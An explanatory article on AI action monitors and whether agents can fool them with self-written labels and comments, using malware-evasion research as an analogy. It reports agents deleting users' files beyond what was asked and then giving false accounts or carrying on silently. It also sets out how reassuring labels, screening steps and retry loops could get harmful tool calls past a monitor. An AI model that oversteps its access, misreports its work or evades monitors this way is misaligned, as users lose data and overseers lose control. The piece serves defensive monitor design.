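# Can an AI agent mislead a monitor that relies on features the agent writes itself?

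## What does an action monitor look at, and which parts does the agent write?

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools such as a web browser, a file editor or a shell (a text interface for giving a computer commands). The model itself only produces text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model receives descriptions of the available tools and writes structured requests to use them, and a surrounding program, called the harness, carries out the requests. Each request, with its arguments, is a tool call. A single session can include hundreds of tool calls.

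Anthropic's *Bash tool*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes how a model uses a shell. The model chooses a command and replies with a block that names it. The developer's application runs the command and returns the output, and the model then requests another command or answers in words. The application owns "the shell process, the timeout, and the safety checks".

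Another program can therefore step in between the request and its execution. An action monitor is a program, often itself an AI model, that judges an agent's actions and can allow, block or flag them. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a harness that allows each proposed call, denies it or asks a person. *HARDE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts a screening step in front of the monitor, so that the monitor model inspects only the calls that need it. Some monitors check actions only after they have happened. OpenAI's monitor for its own internal coding agents works this way, according to the trade news site SecurityBrief New Zealand, so it can flag an action but cannot stop it.

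One reason to automate the job is that people do it badly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. It also announces that an AI monitor will take over most of those approvals. In a study for Anthropic, a research vendor replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 of 1,053 paid testers refused it. The testers were probably more careless than they would be at work, because none of their own files were at stake, but the 97% comes from real use.

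### One deletion: the label, the command and the effect

Suppose a user asks an agent to free some disk space. The agent finds a large folder, which holds the user's scanned family papers, and sends a tool call that deletes it. The agent also writes a short label for the command, "clear temporary files".

The label is a separate field. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's reference documentation, a shell call has a `command`, which is the text to execute, and an optional `description` of what the command does. Only the command is executed, so it would delete the same folder whether the agent left the description blank or wrote "delete the family papers".

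The command constrains the agent more, because it names a program and a target, and naming a different target changes what happens on the disk. But the agent also chose this text, and the text doesn't reliably show the effect. Different commands can have the same effect, and the same command can have different effects depending on its arguments and the machine. A routine build command, for instance, may run a script that a stranger planted in a software package. Most harnesses nevertheless filter shell commands by matching the command string against patterns. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents mishandling files, and in 52 of them such a filter had failed because it checked the string instead of the effect.

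A monitor can also look at the action's effect, which here is that certain paths no longer exist and the disk has more free space. The agent causes this effect but doesn't write a description of it, and it could change the effect only by taking a different action.

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, here harmful and harmless. A feature is any property of an input that a classifier or monitor uses to decide. A *self-authored surface feature* is one that the agent writes and can change without changing what its action does. The label qualifies because the agent writes it and can easily change it without affecting the action. The user's request doesn't qualify, because the user wrote it, and neither does the number of files deleted, because changing that number would change the action.

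The command's comments, its variable names and the choice between equivalent programs are surface features, but the folder it removes is not. Whether a monitor relies on surface features also depends on its design. An agent can write the same file path in several ways, so a monitor that compared the raw spelling would rely on a surface feature. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code expands every path given to its file tools into one absolute form before any check runs, so the check depends on which file the call touches.

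Most surface labels are presumably accurate, and a good one can help a reader understand a long, cryptic command. But nothing in the system ensures that a label matches the action it describes, so some designers withhold it from the monitor. In an example from *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), the model may output only an action from a permitted list and a note that the system treats as untrusted, and the monitor never receives the note. The example consists of four runs with one small model, so it shows that the mechanism works but not how much harm the design would prevent.

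### Two error rates, and why rare harm makes false alarms expensive

A monitor's false-negative rate is the share of harmful cases it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags or blocks.

If 10 of 1,000 actions are harmful, a monitor that misses 10% of harmful actions and flags 10% of harmless ones will catch 9 of the harmful actions and also flag 99 of the 990 harmless ones. Only 9 of its 108 alarms, or one in twelve, are real, even though it classifies 90% of each kind of action correctly.

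In general, if a share $p$ of actions is harmful, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{p\,(1-\mathrm{FNR})}{p\,(1-\mathrm{FNR}) + (1-p)\,\mathrm{FPR}}$$

where FNR and FPR are the two error rates. As $p$ shrinks, the false alarms swamp everything else. With 10 harmful actions in 100,000, the same monitor still catches 9 but now raises 9,999 false alarms. To get back to one real alarm in twelve, its false-positive rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to 0.1%.

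Measured false-alarm rates can be far higher than 10%. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a test that replayed recorded agent runs through generic monitoring rules. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, but also 29.3% of the harmless runs. If one run in a hundred were an attack, those rules would produce about 7 real alarms and 290 false ones per thousand runs.

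One in a hundred is also a high estimate. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's internal monitor reviewed tens of millions of coding sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them on sessions in which staff were deliberately testing it. It raised none at the highest level. That puts the detected cases below one session in ten thousand, though the monitor may have missed others. In an Anthropic study summarised in Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, most agent actions were low-risk and reversible, and only a tiny fraction could not be undone.

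False alarms waste people's time and also lead them to switch the protection off. In 80 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the user had let the agent's actions through without review. One user turned off delete protection so that an agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

An operator, meaning whoever runs the agent, therefore has good reason to reduce a monitor's false alarms, and trusting the labels is an easy way to do it. If the monitor approves any action with a routine-sounding label, it raises fewer false alarms and its average accuracy improves, because most actions are harmless and most labels are true. But it also approves the deletion labelled "clear temporary files". A test on ordinary traffic would barely show this loss, because such cases are rare there.

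### Harm without a hostile agent

This can happen without the agent intending to deceive. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: overeagerness, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a misaligned model. Any of these could explain the disk-space example.

An overeager agent serves the user's aim but goes further than the user would approve. Here, it has information that the folder is not temporary but deletes it anyway because it is the largest thing in the way, and the label makes the deletion sound acceptable. Anthropic's internal incident log contains a similar case, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" of a code project and the agent tried to delete branches from the remote copy, though the user may have meant only the local ones.

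In an honest mistake, the agent has misidentified the folder, and its label contains the same error. Real cases closely resemble this example. In July 2026 users of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 found files missing, and the AI Incident Database opened an entry on the deletions. Willison (2026) quotes an explanation from OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux. In the most common case, he said, the model tried to redefine the variable that points to the user's home folder, in order to set up a temporary directory, and deleted the home folder by mistake. "Remove temporary directory" would have accurately described what the model was attempting. The software company Docker recounts another case, in which a user gave an agent permission to delete only temporary Office files, and the agent deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*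 (2026), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, attributes the deletion and a 30-hour outage to an agent that misinterpreted a routine task.

Prompt injection is text placed in material an AI model reads, intended to act as an instruction to the model. A file on the disk could contain such text, and the attacker who wrote it could influence both the deletion and its label. A misaligned model pursues a goal of its own, and it would write the label deliberately to hide that goal.

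A monitor that reads the tool call receives the same command and the same label in all four cases. It doesn't need to distinguish between them because, according to Anthropic, "In all four cases, the defense is to block the action."

Among the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, 130 involved a model that took a wrong action, 56 a model that did not follow its instructions and 21 prompt injection, with some overlap. People post what they notice and what shocks them, so the proportions are rough, but plain error is by far the most common cause. The agents' own accounts were poor whatever the cause. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. In 21% it acknowledged the harm and apologised, and in 11% it gave a false account. One agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. In their threat model, Jin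 and colleagues likewise treat the model as an unreliable component that attackers can manipulate, not as a malicious party.

When an agent makes an honest mistake, its label and its command both reflect the same misreading, so they agree. A monitor that compares them finds nothing wrong and may even count the agreement in the action's favour. The label isn't an independent check, because it comes from the model that made the mistake.

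### The comparison with malware, and where it breaks down

People who build detectors for malware (malicious software) have faced a similar problem for decades. A malware classifier extracts features from a file, such as its size, the text strings it contains and the system functions it calls, and uses them to predict whether the file is malicious. The malware author wrote the file, so every feature comes from the person the classifier is supposed to catch, who can change many of them without changing the damage the program does. An agent is in a comparable position when it writes the command, the label, the comments and often the script that the command will run. Malware researchers have measured how far this control goes on real files and against working detectors, so their results are useful here.

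Ideas from malware detection need some adjustment before they apply to agents. A suspicious file comes with no trustworthy statement of what its recipient wanted, but an agent works under instructions. If an agent told to "free some disk space" deletes the family papers, a monitor can compare the deletion with the instruction and see that the user never mentioned the papers. The operator also controls the environment where the agent runs, so the harness can log each command before running it, refuse it, or inspect the disk afterwards. For example, Claude Code can record which files in a code repository a shell command changed, although Anthropic describes the list as best effort and advises against using it to enforce a policy. Malware analysts can also run a file in an isolated machine, but they seldom control the machine where the harm would occur.

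Malware authors also differ in intent, because they try to evade detection and can test a file against detectors many times before releasing it. An agent that has mistaken one folder for another does neither, so success rates from malware experiments probably overstate the danger from honest mistakes. They are a better guide to prompt injection, where a human attacker can test attacks beforehand, and to a capable model with a goal of its own.

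An agent monitor has a harder task than a malware detector because it needs more context. Malware does damage on almost any machine it runs on, but exactly the same command to delete a folder can be helpful or harmful, depending on whose folder it is and what the user wanted. The agent can easily supply a one-line summary of that context, since it has usually just looked inside the folder.

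## Why is changing a feature different from changing the program it describes?

An attacker who wants to change a malware detector's verdict can't directly edit the list of features it uses, because the detector computes that list from the program. The attacker has to edit the program and see how the list changes.

Many feature lists would pass the detector, but only some describe a program that runs and still does its damage. *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* (Quiring, Maier and Rieck, 2019) noted that research on fooling classifiers had paid little attention to this constraint and often assumed that an adversary could change features almost at will. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues, 2025), which extends a 2020 conference paper, formalizes the difference and makes precise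 the question of which inputs an adversary controls.

### Real objects and their feature lists

The *problem space*, written $\mathcal{Z}$, is the set of real objects that a classifier might receive, such as programs, documents or an agent's actions. The *feature space*, $\mathcal{X}$, is the set of feature lists, or vectors, that the classifier sees. A function called the feature mapping connects them:

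$$\varphi:\mathcal{Z}\to\mathcal{X},\qquad x=\varphi(z)$$

A feature extractor takes an object $z$ and returns its vector $x$. In many malware detectors, each position in the vector records whether the program has a certain property, such as containing a particular text string, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The classifier computes a suspicion score $h(x)$ and flags the object if the score reaches a threshold $\tau$.

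A *feature-space attack* is a search for a change $\delta$ to the feature vector $x$ of a flagged object such that $h(x+\delta)<\tau$. A *problem-space attack* applies a sequence of real alterations, $T$, to the object $z$ itself. It succeeds if $T(z)$ still does what the original did and $h(\varphi(T(z)))<\tau$.

Changing a digital image's features is almost the same as changing the image, because the classifier's input is the grid of pixel values. Anyone who has worked out which values would fool the classifier already has the picture. With software, someone who has worked out a feature vector that would pass still has to find a program that produces it.

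Some evaluations therefore test the two attacks separately. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes an evaluation with two tracks, both limited to detectors that flag at most 1% of harmless Android apps. In one track, the attacker edits the feature vectors directly and may change up to 100 of about 1.46 million yes/no features. In the other, the attacker changes the apps themselves, again altering at most 100 features, and the defenders may choose what to extract from the apps.

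### Why nobody can run the mapping backwards

An attacker who has a passing feature vector generally has no way to compute a program with those features. Researchers call this the inverse-mapping problem.

One reason is that feature extraction discards most of the program, as *REPLICANT* (2026) points out. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) measured the loss for one widely used kind of Android detector, which looks for 10,000 chosen strings and ignores the rest. Those 10,000 included a median of 28% of the strings extracted from an app in the training year. Two apps that differ only in the ignored strings get identical feature vectors, so no one can tell from the vector which app it came from.

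That loss alone wouldn't stop an attacker, who needs only one program with the right vector. The more serious obstacle is that some vectors have no program at all. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, give an example from detecting botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. A detector may look at the total number of bytes sent, the number of connections and the bytes per connection. The total must equal the product of the other two. A vector with 10 connections, 100 bytes per connection and 500 bytes in total might get a very low score, but no network traffic could produce it.

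Quiring and colleagues ran into a similar obstacle with source code. They studied software that identifies programmers by their coding style, using features such as how often a word occurs and how constructs are nested. A vector of these features can describe a combination that the programming language forbids.

It is also hard to predict how editing a program will change its features. In an example from Quiring and colleagues, moving the declaration of one variable a few lines down changes a whole series of features at once. They call the difficulty of going in both directions, from program to features and from features back to program, the "problem-feature space dilemma".

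Attacks on image classifiers also rely on the classifier's score changing smoothly as a pixel changes, which lets an attacker compute which small adjustments lower the score fastest. A program either contains a string or it doesn't, so the step that extracts features from the program has no slope to compute. Attackers can still use the slope of the classifier's score as a rough guide, but they have to find changes to the program itself that move the feature vector in the right direction, often by trial and error.

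### What a real alteration has to satisfy

The formal account puts four constraints on $T$. Together they are written $\Gamma$, and $T(z)\models\Gamma$ means that the altered object satisfies all of them.

The alteration must come from a set of *available transformations*, the changes the attacker is able to make. Herzog and colleagues allow their attackers only to add material to an app, because removing parts risks breaking it. In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) listed the transformations in more detail for a detector that reads reports of what a program did when it ran, which have 13 categories of entry. They judged that an attacker working on a finished program could add entries in all 13 categories and replace entries in 12, but could not remove any without rewriting the source code, which they left out of scope.

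That last exclusion doesn't apply to agents. An agent writes its commands and scripts from scratch, so it can leave something out as easily as add it. It therefore has a wider set of available transformations than most malware experiments allow, at least for the text it produces.

The second constraint, *preserved semantics*, requires the altered object to do what the original did. In the disk-space example, the same folder would still have to disappear. No general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent, so researchers either test the altered program or, like Quiring and colleagues, use only changes designed to preserve its behaviour.

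*Plausibility* means that the result looks normal to a person who inspects it. Quiring and colleagues tested this with 15 participants, who found it hard to tell altered code from unaltered code. How much this constraint limits an attacker depends on whether anyone inspects the result. Claude Code's users approve nearly all the prompts they see, so the constraint probably does little to limit a coding agent's commands.

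The alteration must also survive any automatic cleaning before classification, a property called *robustness to preprocessing*. A cleaning step $A$ must leave the altered object $T(z)$ unchanged, so $A(T(z))=T(z)$. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' experiments with text classifiers, one attack misspelled words and another replaced them with synonyms. A proofreading service filtered out 87.4% of the successful misspelled texts and 7.31% of the successful synonym texts.

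This constraint is the least settled of the four. Herzog and colleagues use the form just given, robustness to preprocessing. Cortellazzi and colleagues instead list "absent artifacts", which emphasizes traces that could reveal an alteration.

Some of these requirements limit how feature values can change. If the attacker can only add material, for example, a yes/no feature can go from 0 to 1 but never back. In this account, $\Omega$ denotes such restrictions on $\delta$. The real constraints determine $\Omega$ but are stricter, because a vector can satisfy every numerical rule without matching any program that a person would find plausible.

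### Side effects, in an example with five features

Suppose an attacker wants a program to have one more feature. The added part usually needs other things in order to fit, such as valid values to work on or declarations that the language insists on, and these can switch on features that the attacker didn't want. The formal account calls them *side-effect features* and writes them as $\eta$:

$$\varphi(T(z)) = x+\delta+\eta$$

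The attacker aims for $x+\delta$ and gets $x+\delta+\eta$.

A hypothetical detector has five yes/no features, A to E. It adds up the weights of the present features and flags any sample that scores 3 or more. The attacker's sample has A and B, so it scores 5. The attacker wants to add C and D because both count as signs of harmlessness.

| Feature | Weight | Original sample | Change on paper | Real change |
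|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | yes | yes | yes |
| B | +2 | yes | yes | yes |
| C | −2 | no | yes | yes |
| D | −2 | no | yes | yes |
| E | +2 | no | no | yes |
| **Score** | | **5** | **1** | **3** |

If only the features are changed, the sample's score drops to 1 and it passes. In the real program, the material that supplies C and D also brings in E, so the score is 3 and the detector still flags the sample.

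The detector caught the altered program only because of the side effect, and only narrowly. If E had a weight of +1, the program would have scored 2 and passed. If E had a weight of −2, the score would have fallen to −1, and the side effect would have helped the attacker. Side effects follow from what a program needs to work, so they don't inherently tend to look suspicious. They can also differ between programs. For example, the same addition would not have this side effect in a sample that already contained E.

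Side effects cannot take a real program's score below the lowest score that any allowed vector can reach, because the program's own vector is also allowed. In this example, that minimum is 1 if the attacker can only add features. An attacker who aims only just below the threshold is not near the minimum, so side effects may move the score either way.

The evidence that side effects protect detectors in practice is weak, even though they make an attacker's results hard to predict. In preliminary experiments, *PAD* (2023) found that side-effect features did not notably reduce the success of attacks on a refined version of a common Android feature set. An attacker who can measure the side effects of a few candidate alterations can avoid the bad ones, and problem-space attacks have beaten working malware detectors. Side effects make attacks more laborious, but a designer who hasn't measured them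 shouldn't count on them to stop an attack.

### When does a change on paper imply a real one?

Two theorems connect the spaces. The first says that a feature-space solution is *necessary*. If some real alteration gets the object past the detector, then some allowed change to its vector does so too:

$$\exists\,T:\;T(z)\models\Gamma,\;\;h(\varphi(T(z)))<\tau\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\exists\,\delta\models\Omega:\;h(x+\delta)<\tau$$

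In the proof, subtracting the original object's vector from the altered object's vector gives a $\delta$. Because the altered object satisfies the real constraints, $\delta$ satisfies the numerical constraints that follow from them, so it is a feature-space solution.

The theorem's contrapositive is more useful to a defender. If no allowed change to the vector would pass, then no real alteration of the program would either, and the defender can establish this without building any programs. In the example, suppose that C is the only feature an attacker could ever add. The lowest possible score is then $5-2=3$, so this sample can't pass. Feature-space attacks can overstate the danger because some that succeed correspond to no real app, which is why Herzog and colleagues call them only a "theoretical upper-bound".

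The guarantee holds only if the defender's list of allowed changes includes everything an attacker can do. If the list leaves something out, the defender will calculate that a detector is safe when it isn't. Including changes that an attacker can't make only makes the detector look worse than it is.

The second theorem gives a *sufficient* condition. A feature-space solution guarantees a real attack if, in addition, the attacker can realise every allowed feature change in a working object, with nothing extra attached:

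$$\forall\,\delta\models\Omega\;\;\exists\,T:\;T(z)\models\Gamma,\;\;\varphi(T(z))=x+\delta$$

An attacker who can change each feature without affecting the others can first work out a feature vector that passes the monitor, then change the features one at a time to match it. Someone editing the pixels of a digital image is roughly in this position.

The condition covers "every allowed change", although an attack strictly needs only one successful change. It is this broad because the attacker has to *know* how to make that change. A suitable program may exist, but the attacker can't use it without a way to find it.

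Most software falls between the cases the two theorems cover. An attack isn't ruled out, because some feature vector would pass the monitor, but it isn't guaranteed either, because the attacker can't make every feature change they want in the actual program. Whether an attack succeeds depends on which alterations the attacker can find, and only experiments can show that.

### The part of the input that an adversary controls

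A corollary to the second theorem covers the common case in which an attacker has free control over some features and not over others. Let $S$ be the set of features that the attacker can set to any allowed value without side effects. The attacker can then ignore all the others and search within $S$. If a passing vector exists that differs from the original only in $S$, a real attack exists:

$$\exists\,\delta\models\Omega:\;\;\delta_i=0\text{ for all }i\notin S,\;\;h(x+\delta)<\tau$$

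This lets a defender calculate whether manipulation could work. The defender lists the features that the adversary can set freely, holds the rest at their true values, and checks whether the free features alone can change the verdict. In the five-feature detector, an adversary who controls only C can bring the score down to 3, and the sample stays flagged. An adversary who controls both C and D can bring it down to 1. Changing the weights of C and D from −2 to −1 would keep the score at 3 or above whatever the adversary did with them, but harmless programs containing C or D would look a little more suspicious.

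A surface feature that the agent writes itself, such as the label in the disk-space example, belongs in $S$. The agent has no inverse-mapping problem to solve, because it can directly write the label that would reassure the monitor. The number of files deleted does not belong in $S$, because changing it usually changes the amount of free space too, much as the botnet's byte counts change together.

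The gap between the two spaces hinders malware authors, but it gives no protection when the feature is a label. If a reassuring label is enough to change the verdict, the corollary implies that the monitor has a real weakness, whether or not anyone has exploited it yet. Nobody can try every possible label on a monitor that is itself a language model. But if the monitor never receives the label, as in the design that keeps an untrusted note out of its input, the label is no longer part of $\varphi$ and its wording cannot affect the score.

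A monitor that passes this test isn't necessarily safe. The calculation finds the weaknesses that are easiest for an adversary to exploit, but an adversary may also be able to alter features outside $S$, with side effects, and some of those alterations may mislead the monitor.

### What a defender learns from the gap

A common way to strengthen a classifier is to train it on attacks labeled with the right answers. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether training on impossible examples from feature-space attacks would protect a malware classifier against realistic ones. In their experiments, feature-space attacks, which edit only the vector, took 0.002 seconds per example, while altering a real program took 45 seconds, over 20,000 times as long.

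Whether training on impossible examples protected a model from realistic attacks depended on the domain. On three sets of botnet traffic, the original detectors caught 0%, 85% and 71% of the realistic attacks. After training on vectors that no traffic could produce, all three caught 100%. For text, training on misspellings helped much less than training on synonyms. On a set of film reviews, training on misspellings raised accuracy against one synonym attack from 12% to 20%, while training on synonyms raised it to 28%. For malware, training on impossible examples gave no protection. Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the difference by the direction in which the examples moved through the feature space. The impossible botnet vectors moved in almost the same direction as the realistic ones, but the impossible malware vectors moved in a different direction and not as far. The botnet test was also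 milder, because its "realistic" attack changed only the vectors, within the known rules, and didn't alter any actual traffic.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues conclude that a defender should list the changes an attacker can really make and train only against those. They did this with a type of model used in a well-known commercial antivirus product. Their simulated attacker got past the model almost every time at first, but almost never after several rounds of retraining.

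An attacker has to produce a working program, but a defender needs only the feature vector that such a program would have. Editing the behaviour reports directly, under rules that kept each report consistent with a program that could exist, cut the time for a full training run from an estimated seven years to about 45 hours.

The result applies only to the listed changes, and it depends on how well the simulated attacker searched. The theorem ties the model's robustness to what the best possible attacker with those abilities could achieve, but a trained attacker that finds nothing may not be the best possible one.

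Lists like theirs show which features are easy to change, and the preprocessing constraint is a good place to start. An attacker would be unwise to depend on anything that a cleaning step might remove. A defender can use the same reasoning. If a step can remove or standardise a feature without affecting what the program does, then whoever wrote the program could have changed that feature just as easily. For example, any formatting tool can rewrite the indentation of source code, so Quiring and colleagues barred their attack from changing layout because that would have made the task too easy. The attack still cut the accuracy of two attribution methods from over 88% to 1%, which means that removing the most easily changed features leaves many others that an attacker could use.

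Classifiers still learn to use features that are easy to change because those features often work on ordinary data. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues give the example of specific filenames, which may be correlated with malware in the training set even though a malware author could replace them with any others. Using these filenames improves the detector's accuracy on similar data.

Some features of a shell command, such as its comments, spacing and path spellings, are easy to change without changing what the command does. Claude Code standardises path spellings by expanding file paths into one absolute form. A monitor's designer could go further and run the monitor twice on the same actions, once as the agent wrote them and once with the labels and comments removed and the paths standardised. If the monitor allows an action in the first run but blocks it in the second, the action got through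 because of text that the agent could easily have written differently without changing what the action does.

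## How often have malware classifiers been misled by features the author controls?

Researchers misled malware classifiers in most of the experiments described here, but the share of files that evaded detection ranged from a few percent to nearly all. The results vary partly because the detectors and attackers differed, and partly because researchers counted evasions differently.

### Counting evasions

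Researchers test evasion by altering malicious files and counting how many the detector then misses. But detectors also miss a lot of unaltered malware. The Android detectors in *REPLICANT* misclassified 63.8% of the unaltered malware from 2022. Counting those files as evasions would credit the attacker with the detector's ordinary failures, so researchers usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of originally caught files that the detector misses after they are altered.

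The false-positive rate also has to stay fixed, because a detector that flags every file misses no malware. Researchers run the detector on harmless files and set its threshold to flag, say, 1% of them before starting the attack. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) tested nine versions of a Windows malware detector at false-positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%, which they call typical for such products.

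Comparing two detectors by attack success rate can mislead, because each rate counts only the files that detector caught before the attack. Suppose detector A catches 900 of 1,000 malicious files, and detector B catches only the 300 most blatant. An attack then hides 450 of the files that A caught, none of them among those 300. The attack success rate is 50% against A and 0% against B, but A still catches 450 of the altered files, while B catches 300.

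Li and colleagues therefore attack only the files that every detector under comparison caught. If $C$ is that common set, the attack success rate against a detector with score $h$ and threshold $\tau$ is

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{|\{z\in C:\;h(\varphi(T(z)))<\tau\}|}{|C|}$$

where, as before, $\varphi(T(z))$ is the feature vector of the altered file. In the example, $C$ contains the 300 blatant files, and the attack fails on all of them against both detectors.

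A drawback of the common set is that the weakest detector largely determines what is in it. Across the nine versions, the set held between 54 and 541 files, depending on the month and the threshold, all of them easy for all nine to detect. Results on such files may understate how well an attack works on less obvious malware.

An attack success rate is also hard to interpret without the ordinary detection rate. The version with the lowest success rate for one attack, 3.2%, caught only 31.3% of unaltered malware. Another version had an attack success rate of 5.1% but caught 70.0%. If those attack success rates held for all the malware each version caught, the first would stop about 303 of 1,000 altered malware files and the second about 664.

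### Early results on Android and a commercial product

DREBIN, an Android malware classifier from 2014, records whether an app requests certain permissions, makes certain system calls or contains certain network addresses. It gives each yes/no feature a weight and adds up the weights, like the five-feature detector in the earlier example. Sec-SVM is a hardened version that spreads the weight more evenly across features, so an attacker has to change more of them to alter the verdict.

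The 2020 conference paper that Cortellazzi and colleagues later extended used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018 to show that an attacker can alter real malicious apps to get them past both DREBIN and Sec-SVM. *REPLICANT* repeated that attack in 2026 on newer apps. The attacker could practise on a detector of the same type, trained on different apps, and had twenty tries per app against the real one. Across three sets of features, the attack succeeded on an average of 99.1% of the apps against DREBIN's type of classifier and 98.7% against Sec-SVM.

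The hardening did help against a less skilled attacker who chose additions at random. That attacker's success rate was 74.2% against the ordinary classifier and 54.3% against Sec-SVM. Spreading the weights makes a few random additions less likely to change the verdict, but it gives little protection against someone who can work out which additions count most.

In 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber got CylancePROTECT, a commercial antivirus product that relied on a machine-learning model, to classify known malware as clean by adding strings copied from the computer game Rocket League. The method worked on close to 90% of a sample of 384 malicious files. The strings did not change what the malware did. The vendor disputed that the bypass was universal and issued a fix.

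The researchers attribute the weakness to a correction the vendor had added to stop the product from flagging certain harmless programs. An operator who lets a monitor trust routine-sounding labels would be making a similar correction for the same reason.

### A file sorter inside Gmail

A large mail service receives too many attachments to run its best scanners on all of them, so it sorts them first. Gmail used Magika, an open-source Google model that identifies file types, to help decide which specialised scanner should examine each attachment. If Magika misidentifies a malicious PDF as another type of file, the PDF goes to a scanner that isn't built to find malware in PDFs.

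*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) tested Magika on 1,130 files, ten from each of the 113 types it recognised. At the time, the public model was identical to the one in Gmail, so the researchers could calculate on their own computers which changes would mislead it. Changing five bytes was enough to mislead Magika on about 90% of the files. The files could be several megabytes long, but Magika used only 1,536 bytes of each.

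That first test ignored whether the files would still open. A second test, on seven common formats including PDF, Word documents and JavaScript, allowed only changes that kept the format valid. The attack needed to change 13 bytes to reach a 90% success rate, and it succeeded on every file when there was no limit on the number of bytes. So the format requirement made the attack only slightly harder.

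With permission from the Gmail team, the researchers then sent a malicious PDF through Gmail to another account of their own, and it arrived. This shows that the whole pipeline could fail, but not how often. They had picked a PDF that popular antivirus scanners already missed, and it arrived in a form that some recipients' computers would not recognize. The files in this demonstration were the only ones they checked to confirm that the malicious function still worked.

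Several standard defences did poorly. Retraining a private copy of the model cut the success rate of attacks that changed ten bytes from about 90% to 35%, but attackers regained much of that loss by training several practice copies. Training the model on attacks that changed up to ten bytes lowered its accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training it on attacks that changed up to fifteen lowered it to below 90%. Attacks that changed more bytes than the training attacks still succeeded.

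Google instead adopted a defence that uses a secret key to scramble a file's bytes before the private model receives them. The scrambling applies one round of AES, a standard encryption method, to each block of 16 bytes. The model learns to recognise file types from the scrambled bytes. An attacker who studies the public model can no longer tell how a given change will affect the private one. In the tests, even an attacker with extensive computing resources had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

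The attacker can still change the same bytes, but no longer knows which changes will help. The defence therefore fails if the attacker gets the private model and its key. Nasr and colleagues also found that even random changes could still cause errors if there were enough of them.

A similar risk arises wherever a quick check decides whether a slower one runs. In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) built a detector with three layers. The first matches known patterns, the second is a model that reads the file, and the third runs the program in an emulator and examines its behaviour. In the standard version, the emulator ran every file that the first two layers didn't flag, taking more than four seconds per file on average. Letting the second layer clear files on its own made the system about ten times faster. But if it cleared too many,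 an attacker could defeat the whole system by fooling that one layer.

The screening step that Liu and colleagues put in front of an agent monitor has the same weakness as these malware classifiers. If the agent's wording makes the screen classify a tool call as routine, the monitor never examines that call, no matter how accurate the monitor is.

### Evasion with only a yes or no

Most attackers don't have a copy of the detector they face. In the main experiments of *REPLICANT*, the attacker sees only whether the detector classifies an app as malicious, and can query it at most twenty times per app. The attacker is a program that trains on a separate detector, learning by trial and error which pieces of harmless code to add and when to test the result. It then uses what it learned against the real target.

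The researchers tested the attack on seven Android detectors with three sets of features, in 1,764 combinations of practice detector and target. On average, 78.8% of the apps evaded detection. When the practice detector was of the same type as the target and used the same features, 96.6% did, after an average of 3.6 tests per app. When the two differed in type, features and the period their training data covered, 73.0% did.

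The answers from the target account for much of this. When the attacker prepared the apps against the practice detector and submitted them without adapting to the target's verdicts, only 43.3% got through. The choice of additions mattered less than one might expect. An attacker that picked additions at random, and also chose at random when to test, reached 59.4%. Harmless material lowered the scores so readily that skill added only about 19 percentage points. (Microsoft has used models that rule this out, because their scores cannot fall when a feature is added.)

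A monitor that blocks a tool call and lets the agent try again also gives the agent a yes-or-no answer. An agent that rewrites a blocked command and its label until some version passes has carried out a crude search of the same kind, even if it didn't intend to evade the monitor. Ending the session or calling a person after a few refusals would limit the number of answers the agent gets.

The 78.8% depends partly on how the researchers set up the experiment. They counted an app as malware if at least two antivirus products flagged it. Raising the minimum to four made the detectors' task easier, but the attack also did better, at 94.1%, partly because the attacker's practice detectors improved too. The experiment also used recorded effects of each addition on an app's features, so its realism depends on those records and on earlier work showing that the additions leave an app working.

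### Why the results differ so much

Detectors are much easier to mislead with malware newer than their training data. When *REPLICANT* used malware from the same year as the target's training data, 70.0% of the modified apps evaded detection. This rose to 89.4% with malware from two years later and 95.4% with malware from three years later. The detectors had caught all of these apps in their original form, but they caught the newer ones by a smaller margin, so less modification was needed to evade detection.

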